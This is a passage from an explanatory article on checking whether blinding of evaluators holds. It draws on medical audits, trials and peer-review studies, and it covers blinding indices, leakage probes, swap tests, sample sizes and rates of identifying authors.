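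A Norwegian study, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), shows why normal cases matter. Five radiologists independently scored 239 examinations from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). An examination counted as flagged if at least two radiologists scored it 2 or higher, a low threshold because 2 means "probably benign".

| Type of examination | Flagged by at least two blinded radiologists |
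|---|---|
| Normal | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| False alarm at the original screening | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Before a cancer found at the next screening | 39 of 91 (43%) |
| Before an interval cancer | 2 of 19 (11%) |

The radiologists flagged normal examinations slightly more often than those that came before a cancer. Without the normal cases, the 39 flagged examinations would have looked like 39 missed cancers. The same radiologists then reviewed the cancers using the later images and laboratory findings, and concluded that 18 of the 110 were real misses.

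The five radiologists were not asked to guess which women later developed cancer, and Subelack and colleagues don't describe asking theirs. But a suspicion score is fairly close to a guess, and there is little sign in the Norwegian scores that the radiologists had identified those women. They may still have realized that the set was unusual, because almost half of the examinations preceded a cancer. In the trial that supplied the examinations, screening had found cancer in 95 of 14,380 women, or 0.7%.

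### Re-reading heart tracings from labour

Midwives and doctors monitor a baby's heart rate during labour for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. A national committee in New Zealand reviewed the care of babies who developed encephalopathy (disturbed brain function in the first week of life). It noted that its reviewers could not fairly judge the heart rate tracings because they knew what had happened to the babies.

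Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography*, therefore hid 35 of these tracings among 105 from healthy babies. Five midwives and five obstetricians read all 140, with a brief clinical history for each. They knew only that they were taking part in a quality improvement project. Every tracing came from the second-to-last hour before birth, so the reviewers couldn't learn anything from where it stopped.

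On average, the reviewers rated 75% of the tracings from babies with encephalopathy as abnormal, but also 33% of those from healthy babies. They would have acted immediately in 41% of the encephalopathy cases and 13% of the healthy ones. When they reread 30 of the tracings a year later, individual reviewers agreed with their own earlier verdicts 63% to 93% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues don't report asking the reviewers to guess the outcomes or what the study was about. A quarter of the tracings came from babies with encephalopathy, which affected only 1.27 in every 1,000 babies born at term in New Zealand, so an experienced midwife might have noticed an unusual number of worrying tracings. The researchers also chose especially healthy babies for comparison, with near-perfect scores at birth, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be on a labour ward.

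Some studies hide more. In *Low sensitivity of the new FIGO classification system for electronic fetal monitoring*, the people reading the tracings had no clinical information. This removes clues in the history, such as whether staff had induced labour. It suits a study of how well a classification system works, but would suit a review of a midwife's decisions less well, because the midwife knew the history.

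### When is a missed finding an error?

McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, argue that reviewers should call a missed finding an error only after testing whether blinded experts would have seen it. Their commentary appeared on a patient-safety site run by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, but it gives their views, not the agency's.

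McNutt and colleagues' main example is a 62-year-old woman who came to hospital with crushing chest pain. Her doctors treated her for a possible heart attack, and she later died of an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. An earlier discussion of the case on the same site called this a diagnostic error, partly because the doctors overlooked a small calcium deposit on her chest X-ray. But they point out that the site had to magnify the X-ray for readers to see the deposit. Before calling this an error, they would want evidence that trained observers who didn't know the outcome would see the deposit and reach the right diagnosis sooner.

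They add that looking for a dissection in every such patient could do more harm than good. They assume that for each patient with a dissection, 250 others have acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood to the heart) and need a blood thinner quickly. If the search delays that treatment and causes death or a heart attack in an extra 1% of those 250, it harms two or three patients for each life it saves. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a reviewer has to ask whether a finding was visible and also what the doctors should have been looking for.

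*Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, a 2025 study of lung cancer, cites reports that more than half of newly diagnosed patients had abnormalities on earlier images. That figure doesn't measure how many of the abnormalities a radiologist should have caught at the time, because an abnormality is much easier to find when you know there is a tumour. Many accusations of error would be harder to sustain if reviewers had to read the earlier images without knowing the diagnosis.

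McNutt and colleagues don't say what share of the blinded experts would have to see the finding. In the New Zealand study, the ten reviewers each caught between 63% and 91% of the abnormal tracings, so even a competent doctor could miss one. The test would also need to include normal X-rays, because an expert who receives a single X-ray from a safety researcher will search it harder than a doctor on a night shift would. If the experts circle similar specks on healthy people's X-rays, spotting the woman's calcium deposit would be little evidence that her doctor should have caught it.

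### Audits that asked for a guess

Few of these studies tested whether the reviewers had worked out the outcome, but a Danish audit did. Krebs, Langhoff-Roos and Bødker (2002), in *Are intrapartum and neonatal deaths in breech delivery at term potentially avoidable?*, studied babies born bottom or feet first in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. They matched each of 12 babies who died with two similar births in which the baby survived. Eleven obstetricians read an account of each birth that stopped when the baby had emerged as far as the navel, then said whether they thought the baby had died and whether the "possible death" was avoidable.

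The majority guessed that the baby had died in five of the 12 births in the final comparison group where it had (42%), and in two of the 23 where it had survived (9%). The majority was therefore right about 26 of 35 births (74%), while guessing "survived" every time would have been right about 66%. This is weak evidence of a leak, because the accounts described real dangers. The obstetricians more often criticised the care of pregnancies with problems such as poor growth or pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) when the baby had died, but a good obstetrician would expect more deaths in those pregnancies. The audit had no baseline for how often someone could guess correctly from these risks alone.

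The obstetricians were asked about a hypothetical death in every case, so the question itself didn't reveal which babies had died. They judged the death avoidable in 58% of the births that ended in death and 17% of the others. They criticised care during labour in 25% and 26% respectively, so if they suspected which babies had died, it doesn't seem to have made them harsher about the labour.

*Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar audit in Norway. Lone Krebs, the first author of the Danish audit, was one of its two blinded reviewers. The reviewers read summaries that left out the baby's condition at birth and afterwards, and predicted whether each baby had died. The summaries came from Solveig Bjellmo, who had already reviewed the full records and knew the outcomes. The paper doesn't report how often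 the predictions were right, which would have helped show whether her summaries gave the outcomes away.

The hospital records also contained possible clues to the outcome. Among births where labour had begun, staff had recorded the presence or absence of a paediatrician for all 16 babies who died, but for only 18 of 23 who survived. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it would also fit with people documenting a birth more carefully after a death. Staff had also used forceps to deliver the baby's head in seven of ten vaginal births that ended in death and five of 14 that didn't. Forceps suggest a difficult birth, but they are also part of the care under review.

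The final Norwegian ratings came from a meeting of all four reviewers, two of whom knew the outcomes. The group found fault with the care in 37% of the hospital births that ended in death and 7% of the others. In the Danish audit, where the reviewers were blinded, the figures were 42% and 30%. Bjellmo and colleagues suggest that care had improved by the time of their study, which might explain why they criticised so few of the survivors' births. But reviewers who know that a baby survived may be more forgiving, and comparing the two audits can't separate these explanations.

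### Rewriting the record

The most detailed evidence about clues in medical records comes from a British trial of screening for prostate cancer, although the hidden fact was who had been invited to screening, not an outcome. Williams, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee*, describe how doctors read summaries of the records of men who had died and decided whether prostate cancer had killed them. The doctors weren't supposed to know whether the trial had invited each man for a PSA test, a blood test that can detect the disease. The researchers asked the doctors to guess, with "unsure" as an option, and to give their reasons.

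The doctors noticed the order and timing of tests, the lack of a PSA result, and whether a man had symptoms at diagnosis. They guessed "not invited" for 68% of the men in the uninvited group and 46% of those in the invited group. The second figure is high partly because many invited men never took the test, so their records looked like those of uninvited men.

The researchers then tightened the rules for writing summaries. They gave only the month and year of early tests and treatments, because exact dates could reveal the standard sequence that men followed after a positive screening test. They also cut most of the PSA results, because one treatment offered to invited men involved very regular testing, and removed the man's age at diagnosis from the closing overview. After these changes, the doctors guessed "not invited" for 46% of the men in each group.

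Deleting direct references to a man's trial group would probably not have been enough to hide it. Williams and colleagues cite PIVOT, an earlier trial that compared prostate surgery with observation, in which reviewers correctly guessed the treatment in more than two thirds of cases despite such deletions. Short summaries are easier to standardise than full medical notes, where even the wording of a hospital letter can hint at how doctors found the cancer. The doctors in the British trial didn't seem to need the extra detail. They rated the summaries 8.7 out of 10 on average both before and after the change, and were just as confident in their decisions about the cause of death.

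## How can evaluators check that blinding held?

The simplest check is to ask the evaluators what they think the result was. The Danish breech audit and the British prostate cancer trial both did this. A journal that hides results could do the same by giving each reviewer a short questionnaire:

1. The reviewer scores the paper and submits the score, which the journal locks.
2. The reviewer guesses whether the main result was positive or negative (here, anything other than positive), or answers "don't know".
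3. The reviewer rates their confidence in the guess.
4. A reviewer who answered "don't know" makes a best guess anyway.
5. The reviewer explains what prompted the guess.

Reviewers should score a paper before they are asked to guess its result, because the question encourages them to look for clues. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, warn that asking trial participants at the wrong time can make them suspicious and so cause the problem the question is meant to detect. A reviewer who has answered the question for one paper will probably read the next with it in mind, so someone marking a batch should finish all the scores before making any guesses. The guesses also have to come before the journal reveals the results, because hindsight bias would lead some reviewers to think they had known all along.

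Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend leaving it out. In their ongoing trial comparing a heart procedure with a sham version, 29% of patients at one site answered "don't know", compared with 72% at another. They attribute the difference to how staff and patients talk to each other. Without the option, people who have no idea should pick an answer at random, although Petroff and colleagues concede that some may not answer.

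The follow-up question in step 4 avoids most of this. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the answers from a 1994 American trial of a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, that used such a question. Among participants who offered an opinion straight away, 77% of those on the statin thought they were taking it, compared with 48% of those on the placebo. Among those who first said "don't know" and then guessed, the figures were 48% and 44%, so they seem to have been telling the truth when they said they didn't know.

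Some researchers combine the guess and the confidence rating in one question. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a study of sham medical devices, offered five answers, from a strong belief that the treatment was a sham to a strong belief that it was real, with "don't know" in the middle.

### The James and Bang indices

Drug researchers usually summarise such guesses with one of two blinding indices. The Bang index, from 2004, gives a separate number for each group. Suppose the group is the reviewers of papers with positive results. Among those who guess, the share who are right would be about a half if they were tossing coins. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 puts coin-tossing at 0 and perfect accuracy at 1, and the result equals correct guesses minus wrong guesses, divided by all guesses. People who answer "don't know" show no sign of knowing, so the index is scaled down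 by multiplying by the share of the group who guessed. The number of guesses then cancels out:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked in that group

It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrongly, to 1, when everyone guesses correctly.

The James index, from 1996, gives one number for the whole study. If D is the share of people who answer "don't know", W is the share of guesses that are wrong, and E is the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the truth, then with the usual weights the formula simplifies to:

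James index = D + (1 − D) × W / (2E)

When equal numbers of people guess in each group, E is 0.5, and the index is 1 minus the share of everyone asked who guessed correctly. The index is 0 if everybody guesses correctly, 0.5 if everybody guesses at random, and 1 if everybody says "don't know".

Here is an invented example with 200 reviewers, each of whom reads one masked paper:

| Actual result of the paper | Guessed positive | Guessed negative | Don't know | Bang index |
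|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (100 reviewers) | 50 | 20 | 30 | (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30 |
| Negative (100 reviewers) | 45 | 25 | 30 | (25 − 45) / 100 = −0.20 |

Reviewers of positive papers were right far more often than wrong, but reviewers of negative papers were wrong far more often than right. The most likely explanation is that both groups tended to guess "positive", perhaps because they know that most published papers report positive results. This habit raises the index for positive papers and lowers it for negative ones, whereas a leak would raise both. The first row looks like a leak only when read on its own.

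Half the difference between the two indices, 0.25, measures the strength of the habit, and half their sum, 0.05, measures how much the guesses had to do with the truth. The habit raises the index for positive papers from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers the index for negative papers from 0.05 to −0.20. So most of the pattern comes from the habit, and there may also be a small leak. The evidence for the leak is weak, because the sum of the indices is 0.10 with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from about −0.12 to 0.32, which includes zero.

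In acupuncture trials, patients commonly guess that they had the real treatment, whichever one they received. In a trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that they had, and so did 19 of the 21 who had a sham version. The Bang index is 1 for the real group and −0.81 for the sham group. The patients' beliefs hardly depended on which treatment they had received, though the first index alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a report on a chiropractic trial, calls this pattern "wishful thinking".

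Petroff and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler index, the share of one group who guess "positive" minus the share of the other group who do. Habits that both groups share don't affect it, but the result depends on how the researcher treats "don't know" answers. In the invented example, the index is 0.07 if the researcher drops them and 0.05 if the researcher splits them evenly between the two guesses. The difference can be much larger. If 15 people in each group guess, all correctly, and the other 85 say "don't know", Petroff and colleagues' method of splitting those answers gives 0.15, while Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' method of dropping them gives 1, the worst possible score.

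The James index depends even more on "don't know" answers. It is 0.625 in the invented example, and many researchers treat anything above 0.5 as successful blinding. If the 60 reviewers who said "don't know" had to guess and split evenly, the index would fall to 0.475, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the papers.

Two studies show how misleading the James index can be. In a 2014 French study, renowned soloists compared new and old violins, and 33 of their 64 guesses about which kind they were playing were right. In a 2023 American trial, cardiologists checked initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist). They were right in 1,130 of their 1,975 guesses about which it was, or 57%, which is very unlikely to be luck with that many guesses. Yet the cardiologists look better blinded on the James index, with 0.68 to the violinists'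 0.52, because they said "don't know" 43% of the time and the violinists only 7%.

The cardiologists' Bang indices were 0.07 and 0.09. These are well inside the usual limits for successful blinding, 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the researcher, but Muñoz Laguna and two colleagues, including Bang, who devised the index, call those limits ad hoc. They recommend choosing the main index before the trial starts and reporting the estimate with its confidence interval instead of relying on a cutoff. Researchers should also publish the counts, since anyone can calculate all of the indices from them.

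### Are the guesses worth collecting?

Sackett's objection, that guesses at the end of a trial reflect hunches as well as leaks, came from experience with a trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, in people at risk of a stroke. According to Webster and colleagues, the trial's clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better, so they assumed that patients who did well had taken it, but aspirin worked better. The clinicians' guesses reflected their expectations and would have been a misleading measure of the blinding.

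Senn (2004) argued in *Authors have blinkered view of blinding* that a successful double-blind trial should lead to "unblinding through efficacy". If a drug works very well, patients and doctors will notice who is getting better, so a high blinding index could be a sign of a good drug.

Arguments like these affected CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials that more than 400 journals explicitly supported by 2010. The 2001 version included a request for authors to report how they had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) removed this request in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, citing a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and theoretical doubts about whether any such assessment was valid.

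The 2025 version doesn't restore it. CONSORT's *How blinding was achieved* gives Sackett's reason, that people who know how a patient fared may guess the treatment from the outcome. It still encourages researchers who test blinding to report their findings completely, along with the limitations. It also says checks before a trial begins may help prevent unblinding during it.

Webster and colleagues think CONSORT was too quick to drop the item. They reply to Sackett that even a mistaken hunch can bias a trial, because doctors who expect more from the patients in one group may treat or assess them differently. This isn't a problem if doctors expect the same from both groups. Their guesses help to show whether their expectations differed.

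Webster and colleagues also point out that a patient can guess correctly for different reasons. One patient may work out that they have the real antidepressant from a side effect, such as a dry mouth, and that belief may make them feel better. Another may work it out because their depression has lifted, which is the benefit the trial is meant to measure. Both patients make the same guess, so Webster and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons, though people may not always know them.

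Webster and colleagues' main example is a trial that seemed to show that vitamin C helped with colds. The vitamin C pills tasted sour and the placebo pills tasted sweet, so many participants worked out which they had. Among those who hadn't, the researchers found no benefit. Webster and colleagues conclude that without data on these guesses, people would have wrongly credited the vitamin. This is plausible, but Sackett's objection applies too. If some people guessed that they had vitamin C because they recovered quickly, leaving them out would remove part of any real benefit.

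Petroff and colleagues would avoid some of the confusion by asking earlier, before the treatment has had a noticeable effect but after a leak would have had time to happen. This only helps if the leak occurs before the benefit. A side effect that takes three weeks to appear would be hard to separate from a benefit that takes as long.

### How the guess baseline helps

Hunches can also produce correct guesses about a hidden outcome, but with masked papers, researchers can often measure how accurate hunches alone would be. This guess baseline removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose that reviewers of masked papers guess the result correctly 68% of the time, while a second group of equally experienced reviewers, who read only the plans registered before data collection, gets 61% right. The second group had only the plans and their own expectations to go on, so the extra seven percentage points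 probably come from something in the masked papers. This comparison is harder in a drug trial because doctors need to see how their patients are doing, so nobody can find out what they would have guessed without that information.

The comparison needs a version of the file that definitely contains no clues. For a medical decision, this might be the notes as they stood when the decision was made. For a finished paper whose authors never registered a plan, there may be no such version, because they wrote every sentence after seeing the results.

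The baseline also doesn't show whether a guess affected the score. If a reviewer marks a paper down after wrongly guessing that it found nothing, the wrong guess lowers the measured guessing accuracy, so blinding would look more successful even though the reviewer was biased.

### Leakage probes

Evaluators' guesses come only after they have finished, too late to improve the redaction. A leakage probe tests the files beforehand, using someone or something other than the evaluators. Webster and colleagues mention a similar method in drug and surgical trials, where researchers film a procedure and ask a professional who knows it to guess whether it was the real treatment.

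For case files, the steps are:

1. Collect files whose outcomes are known.
2. Make two versions of each. One is the redacted file that the evaluators would see, and the other contains only decision-time information.
3. Ask the probe to estimate the probability of each outcome from each version. A human probe should see only one version of any case.
4. Compare the accuracy on the two versions. The gap is the estimate of the leak.
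5. Find the passages responsible by removing them one at a time, improve the redaction, and repeat the test on new files.

Suppose a probe covers 200 charts and is right on 124 of them (62%) using the decision-time notes and on 148 (74%) using the redacted charts. For most charts, the probe gives the same verdict from both versions, so the evidence comes from the charts where the verdicts differ. Say there are 52 of these, and the probe is right from the redacted chart in 38 and from the decision-time notes in 14. If the extra material were useless, the 52 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance in roughly one of every 1,000 tests.

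Probabilities reveal more than plain guesses. If a probe gives the correct outcome a 60% chance from one version and a 90% chance from the other, it is right both times, but the second version leaks much more. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, captures this difference. The squared gap is 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.01 for the second, and a lower score means a more accurate forecast.

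People make good probes because they read as evaluators do, but they are slow and expensive, and they learn from the first few files what to look for. A trained classifier, a program that learns to predict outcomes from examples, can detect patterns that people miss, such as the time between entries in a chart. It needs many files with known outcomes, and the researcher has to train a separate classifier for each version and test it on files not used in training. If all the files come from one hospital, the classifier may also learn that hospital's habits, which would be little help in predicting leaks elsewhere.

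A language model can read the files without special training and try many versions with little effort. But a model that remembers how a famous trial ended will do well on both versions, so the gap will be small and the redaction will seem more effective than it is. Using cases that ended after the model's knowledge cutoff reduces this problem. For a reasoning trace, the probe tries to guess the final answer, and the simplest automated detectors search the text for it.

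### Swap tests

A leakage probe can't find leaks that reach evaluators outside the file, such as a remark from the person who sends it. A swap test looks for these by changing the hidden outcome and keeping the visible material exactly the same:

1. Fix the redacted version of each file.
2. Choose at random whether to record its hidden outcome as good or bad.
3. Run the whole evaluation as usual, so that the staff and software that normally handle the true outcome handle the recorded one instead.
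4. Compare the scores for the same file under the two outcomes.

One way to test blinding is to compare scores for two versions of the same file that differ only in the hidden outcome. If scores are systematically higher when the outcome is good, information about it is reaching the evaluators. The source might be a file name, the order of the files, an assistant's tone of voice, or a search tool that lets an AI evaluator look up the case. The test needs different people for the two versions, since someone who remembers a file will repeat their score. An AI evaluator can judge the same file many times, and should, because its scores may vary between runs.

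It helps to include files in which the outcome is visible. In the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues, a good outcome raised supervisors' marks by about one point out of ten. If evaluators show an effect of that size when they can see the outcome and almost none when it is hidden, the blinding is working, at least against leaks from outside the file. If the visible outcome makes no difference either, the evaluators aren't sensitive to outcomes in these cases, and the test reveals little about the blinding. The researchers must also ensure that a false outcome never enters a real patient's record.

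A swap test can't find a clue in the text, because both versions contain it. Asking evaluators to guess the outcome at the end helps with this. Suppose a patient died, and the researchers record the outcome as "recovered" for half the evaluators and "died" for the rest. If evaluators guess "recovered" more often when that is the recorded outcome, they are getting information from outside the file. If most of them guess "died" in both groups, they are working it out from the file, perhaps from a clue the redaction missed or from warning signs the doctor could also see. A leakage probe can then distinguish missed clues from warning signs.

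### How many guesses are enough?

Small checks are unreliable. Researchers need about 194 guesses to have an 80% chance of detecting that evaluators are right 60% of the time when the baseline is exactly 50%. Over 194 guesses, chance alone would produce a score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so evaluators have to score above 57% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

The number depends heavily on the size of the leak:

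| True accuracy (baseline 50%) | Guesses needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures assume that the baseline is known. If the researchers have to estimate it by giving decision-time files to a second group, they need about 388 guesses in each group, or 776 in all, to detect the difference between 50% and 60%. Using the same cases for both versions, as in the probe above, usually reduces the number needed. If 30% of reviewers answer "don't know" and the journal doesn't ask them for a follow-up guess, it needs about 278 reviewers to get 194 guesses.

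The guesses also have to be independent. If ten reviewers each read the same 20 papers, there are 200 guesses but only 20 results to guess, and one sentence that gives away a paper's result could produce ten correct guesses. Researchers should use many papers with a few reviewers each.

By this standard, the early pilots of results-free review were too small to detect any but a large leak, even if the organizers had asked reviewers to guess the results. The *BMC Psychology* pilot had 14 submissions when Button and colleagues reported on it. Two reviewers for each would have made 28 guesses, and at least 20 (71%) would have had to be right to rule out luck in the usual way.

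### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that does no better than its baseline is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nothing leaks. The simplest reason is that the sample may be too small to reveal a leak. If a probe gets 52% of 194 guesses right against a baseline of 50%, its true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 45% to 59%.

The probe may also know less than the evaluators. A general doctor might miss a clue in a chart that a cardiologist would recognise at once, and an outside reader won't remember a conference talk that one of the reviewers attended. Probes should therefore come from the same pool as the evaluators where possible. A language model might miss a clue because of the prompt's wording, so it is worth trying several prompts and planting an obvious clue in a few files to check that the model can find it.

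Average accuracy can hide rare leaks. If 5% of the files fully reveal the outcome and the rest reveal nothing, accuracy rises only from 50% to 52.5%, and detecting this reliably would take more than 3,000 guesses. Confidence ratings are more useful here. If a probe rates its guesses as certain for ten files out of 200 and all ten are right, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,024, and the researcher knows which files to reread.

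Finally, a clue can influence evaluators who couldn't say what the outcome was. A confident tone in an introduction might raise a reviewer's score a little without making the reviewer think "this study worked". Some of Baron and Hershey's subjects showed that people can't be relied on to report what has influenced them. To find out whether a clue changes scores, a researcher has to vary it, for example by giving half the reviewers a neutral rewrite of the introduction, and compare the scores.

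## How often does blinding fail?

No reliable general rate exists for how often blinding to outcomes fails, because few studies have asked blinded evaluators to guess the outcomes. The clearest figure comes from the Danish breech audit, in which obstetricians guessed correctly only slightly more often than they would have by guessing "survived" every time. The Norwegian audit and the two pilots of results-free review published no such figures.

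Systematic reviewers grade the quality of each trial before combining the results, and they could do this without knowing who ran a trial or what it found. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) describes a 1996 experiment in which Jadad and colleagues randomly assigned people to grade reports of clinical trials either openly or blind. The blinded graders gave lower and more consistent scores. Blinding evidently changed their judgement, but we can't tell from the scores how many of them recognised a trial anyway. Largent and Snodgrass also treat the experiment as evidence about hiding authors' names, not results.

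Most measurements of failed blinding concern either the names of authors or the treatments that trial participants received. These rates can't stand in for the missing ones on outcomes, mainly because luck plays such a different part in each. Suppose 60% of evaluators guess correctly. In a trial with a drug and a placebo, that could happen if 20% of them knew the answer and the other 80% tossed coins. A reviewer who picks an author's name at random will almost never be right, so if 60% of reviewers name the author, nearly all of them must have recognised something. The calculation in both cases is:

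share who know = (share correct − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

With outcomes, the guess baseline takes the place of the chance level, and it varies from one set of cases to another.

### Guessing who wrote a paper

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues studied three 2016 computer science conferences: ASE, on software engineering, and OOPSLA and PLDI, on programming languages. Authors left their names off their submissions, and the review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew the identity of at least one author and, if so, whose and how.

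Reviewers guessed an author's name in 14% of reviews at ASE, 30% at OOPSLA and 26% at PLDI. They got at least one author right in 72%, 85% and 74% of those reviews, or 10%, 26% and 19% of all reviews. Across the three conferences, reviewers correctly identified an author in about one review in six.

Every paper had at least three reviews, however, so the chance that at least one reviewer recognised an author was higher. This happened for 25% of the papers at ASE, 50% at OOPSLA and 44% at PLDI. These figures may matter more for a committee that discusses each paper before deciding, since one reviewer can tell the rest.

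Older studies of journals mostly found higher rates than these. Largent and Snodgrass put the success of blinding at between 53% and 79%. The upper end of that range appears to come from a survey that relied on the memories of reviewers for nursing journals, 62% of whom said they could never identify authors and another 17.5% of whom said they could less than a tenth of the time. Studies that asked about a particular manuscript are more informative:

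- At the *American Economic Review*, 51% of reviewers of blinded papers claimed to know the author, and 46% were right.
- At the *American Journal of Public Health*, reviewers claimed to recognise the author or institution in 47% of cases and were right in 84% of those, or 39% of the total.
- At six psychology journals, 36% of 146 reviewers identified an author. The figure fell to 26% when the researchers left out manuscripts with obvious slips, such as a title page that the journal had forgotten to remove or the phrase "in our earlier work".

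Two medical studies from 1998 each measured how often blinding worked at several journals. Justice, Cho and colleagues reported in *Does masking author identity improve peer review quality?* (1998) that it worked for 68% of reviewers at five journals (95% confidence interval 58% to 77%), and for 90% at one of the five. In *Masking author identity in peer review* (1998), Cho, Justice and colleagues surveyed seven journals, three of which had long hidden authors' names, and found that 60% of reviewers could not name an author. Blinding worked about as often at those three journals as at the other four, so experience with running blind review doesn't seem to help much.

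A recent trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* found one of the highest rates of failed blinding. The journal randomly assigned submissions to be reviewed with or without the authors' names, then surveyed the reviewers. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports that about 60% of reviewers who hadn't seen the names knew or suspected who the authors were. Their guesses were fully or partly correct 90% of the time, so about 54% of these reviewers had identified at least some of the authors. PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* reports that 53% made a guess during the first two years of the trial. That figure includes wrong guesses, so it is comparable to Fox's 60%, not the 54%.

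Some conferences ask reviewers whether they know who the authors are but don't check the answers. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers could say that they knew the authors (from a talk or a preprint, for example), had a reasonable guess, or had no idea. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) analysed 451 of the reviews. Reviewers said they knew the authors in 24% of them, had a guess in 19%, and had no idea in 56%. The conference showed reviewers the names after they submitted their reviews, but it hadn't asked them to write down their guesses, so the guesses couldn't be checked.

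Those guesses may have been poor. In an experiment at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference, reviewers who weren't shown authors' names could also guess who had written a submission, and most of the guesses were wrong (Uchida 2025, *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*). But they had much less information than someone reading a full paper with a complete reference list. They read a short description and a two-page summary of work that is usually at an early stage, and 551 of the 657 submissions were not available online at the time.

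### Guessing which treatment someone received

In 2010, CONSORT stopped asking researchers to report tests of blinding, so published rates of blinding failure in trials come from researchers who chose to run a test and publish it. These researchers may not be typical. A team that is worried about its placebo might be more likely to test blinding, or less likely to publish the result.

Raw accuracy is also misleading when nearly everyone guesses that they had the real treatment. In the acupuncture trial, 70% of patients guessed correctly, but only because twice as many had real acupuncture as sham. Averaging the two groups' accuracy gives 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

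The statin trial is a stronger case of failed blinding. By the same average, participants who offered an opinion straight away were right about 65% of the time, and those who guessed only when pressed were right 52% of the time. People can't feel their cholesterol falling, so those with an opinion may have noticed side effects or heard their test results. Drugs that cause a dry mouth or drowsiness should be harder to hide than a statin, as should anything with a distinctive taste, like the vitamin C in the trial of colds.

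Assessors can also identify a treatment from written records without meeting the patient. In PIVOT, the American prostate cancer trial, reviewers correctly guessed whether a man had been assigned to surgery or observation in more than two thirds of cases, even though the researchers had deleted direct references to the assignment. Such rates can change. In the British trial of prostate screening, doctors were at first 22 percentage points more likely to guess "not invited" for men who hadn't been invited to screening than for men who had. The gap disappeared after the researchers rewrote their rules for summaries.

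The table compares these results. The chance levels for guessing authors are approximate because nobody can list everyone who might have written a paper.

| Hidden information | How researchers measured guessing | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: whether a baby died (Danish audit) | Majority verdict of 11 obstetricians | 66%, by always guessing "survived" | 74% correct |
| Authors: three computer science conferences (Le Goues and colleagues) | Optional question on the review form | Near 0% | Correct in 10%, 26% and 19% of reviews |
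| Authors: *American Economic Review* | Survey of reviewers | Near 0% | 46% correct |
| Authors: five medical journals (Justice and colleagues) | Whether reviewers identified an author | Near 0% | 32% identified one |
| Authors: seven medical journals (Cho and colleagues) | Questionnaire asking for names | Near 0% | 40% named one |
| Authors: *Functional Ecology* (Fox) | Survey after the review | Near 0% | About 54% fully or partly correct |
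| Authors: theory conference (Shah) | Reviewers' own report, unchecked | Not applicable | 44% knew or had a guess |
| Treatment: statin or placebo | Participants' first guess, leaving out "don't know" | 50% | About 65%, averaged over the two groups |
| Treatment: real or sham acupuncture | Participants' guesses | 50% | 55%, averaged over the two groups |
| Treatment: surgery or observation (PIVOT) | Reviewers' guesses from edited records | About 50% with equal groups | More than two thirds correct |

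### Why some reviewers recognise more

Experts break blinding more often than other reviewers, although the paper by Le Goues and colleagues can give the opposite impression. Its abstract reports that experts were more likely to guess but no more likely to guess correctly. Their guesses were about as accurate as other reviewers', but because they guessed more often, they identified more authors. At PLDI, self-described experts guessed an author in 34% of their reviews and 74% of those guesses were right, so they identified an author in 25% of reviews. Self-described informed outsiders did so in only about 10%. The gap was similar at ASE (14% against 4%) and narrower at OOPSLA (29% against 18%).

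Cho and colleagues found the same tendency in medicine. The only reviewer characteristic that predicted failed blinding was the share of working time spent on research. Each extra percentage point seems to have raised the odds of recognising an author by about 1%, so a reviewer who spent 80% of their time on research would have had about 1.8 times the odds of one who spent 20%. Years of reviewing made no difference at the six psychology journals. Reviewers probably recognise authors because they know who is currently working on what.

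Blinding also fails more often when the author is well known. Justice and colleagues found that the odds of successfully hiding a generally known author were about 0.3 times those for other authors. A 2003 computer program described by Largent and Snodgrass could identify who wrote a physics paper from its references alone 45% of the time, and 85% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications.

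Authors are easier to recognize in small fields, where only a few people may work on a topic. Reviewers at *Functional Ecology* told Fox and his colleagues that they had identified authors from the location of the research, the species, the methods and the references. At ASE, the most common reason reviewers gave for a guess was the topic of the paper (75 responses). Another 31 responses cited obvious giveaways, such as a reference to the authors' own previous work, dataset or code.

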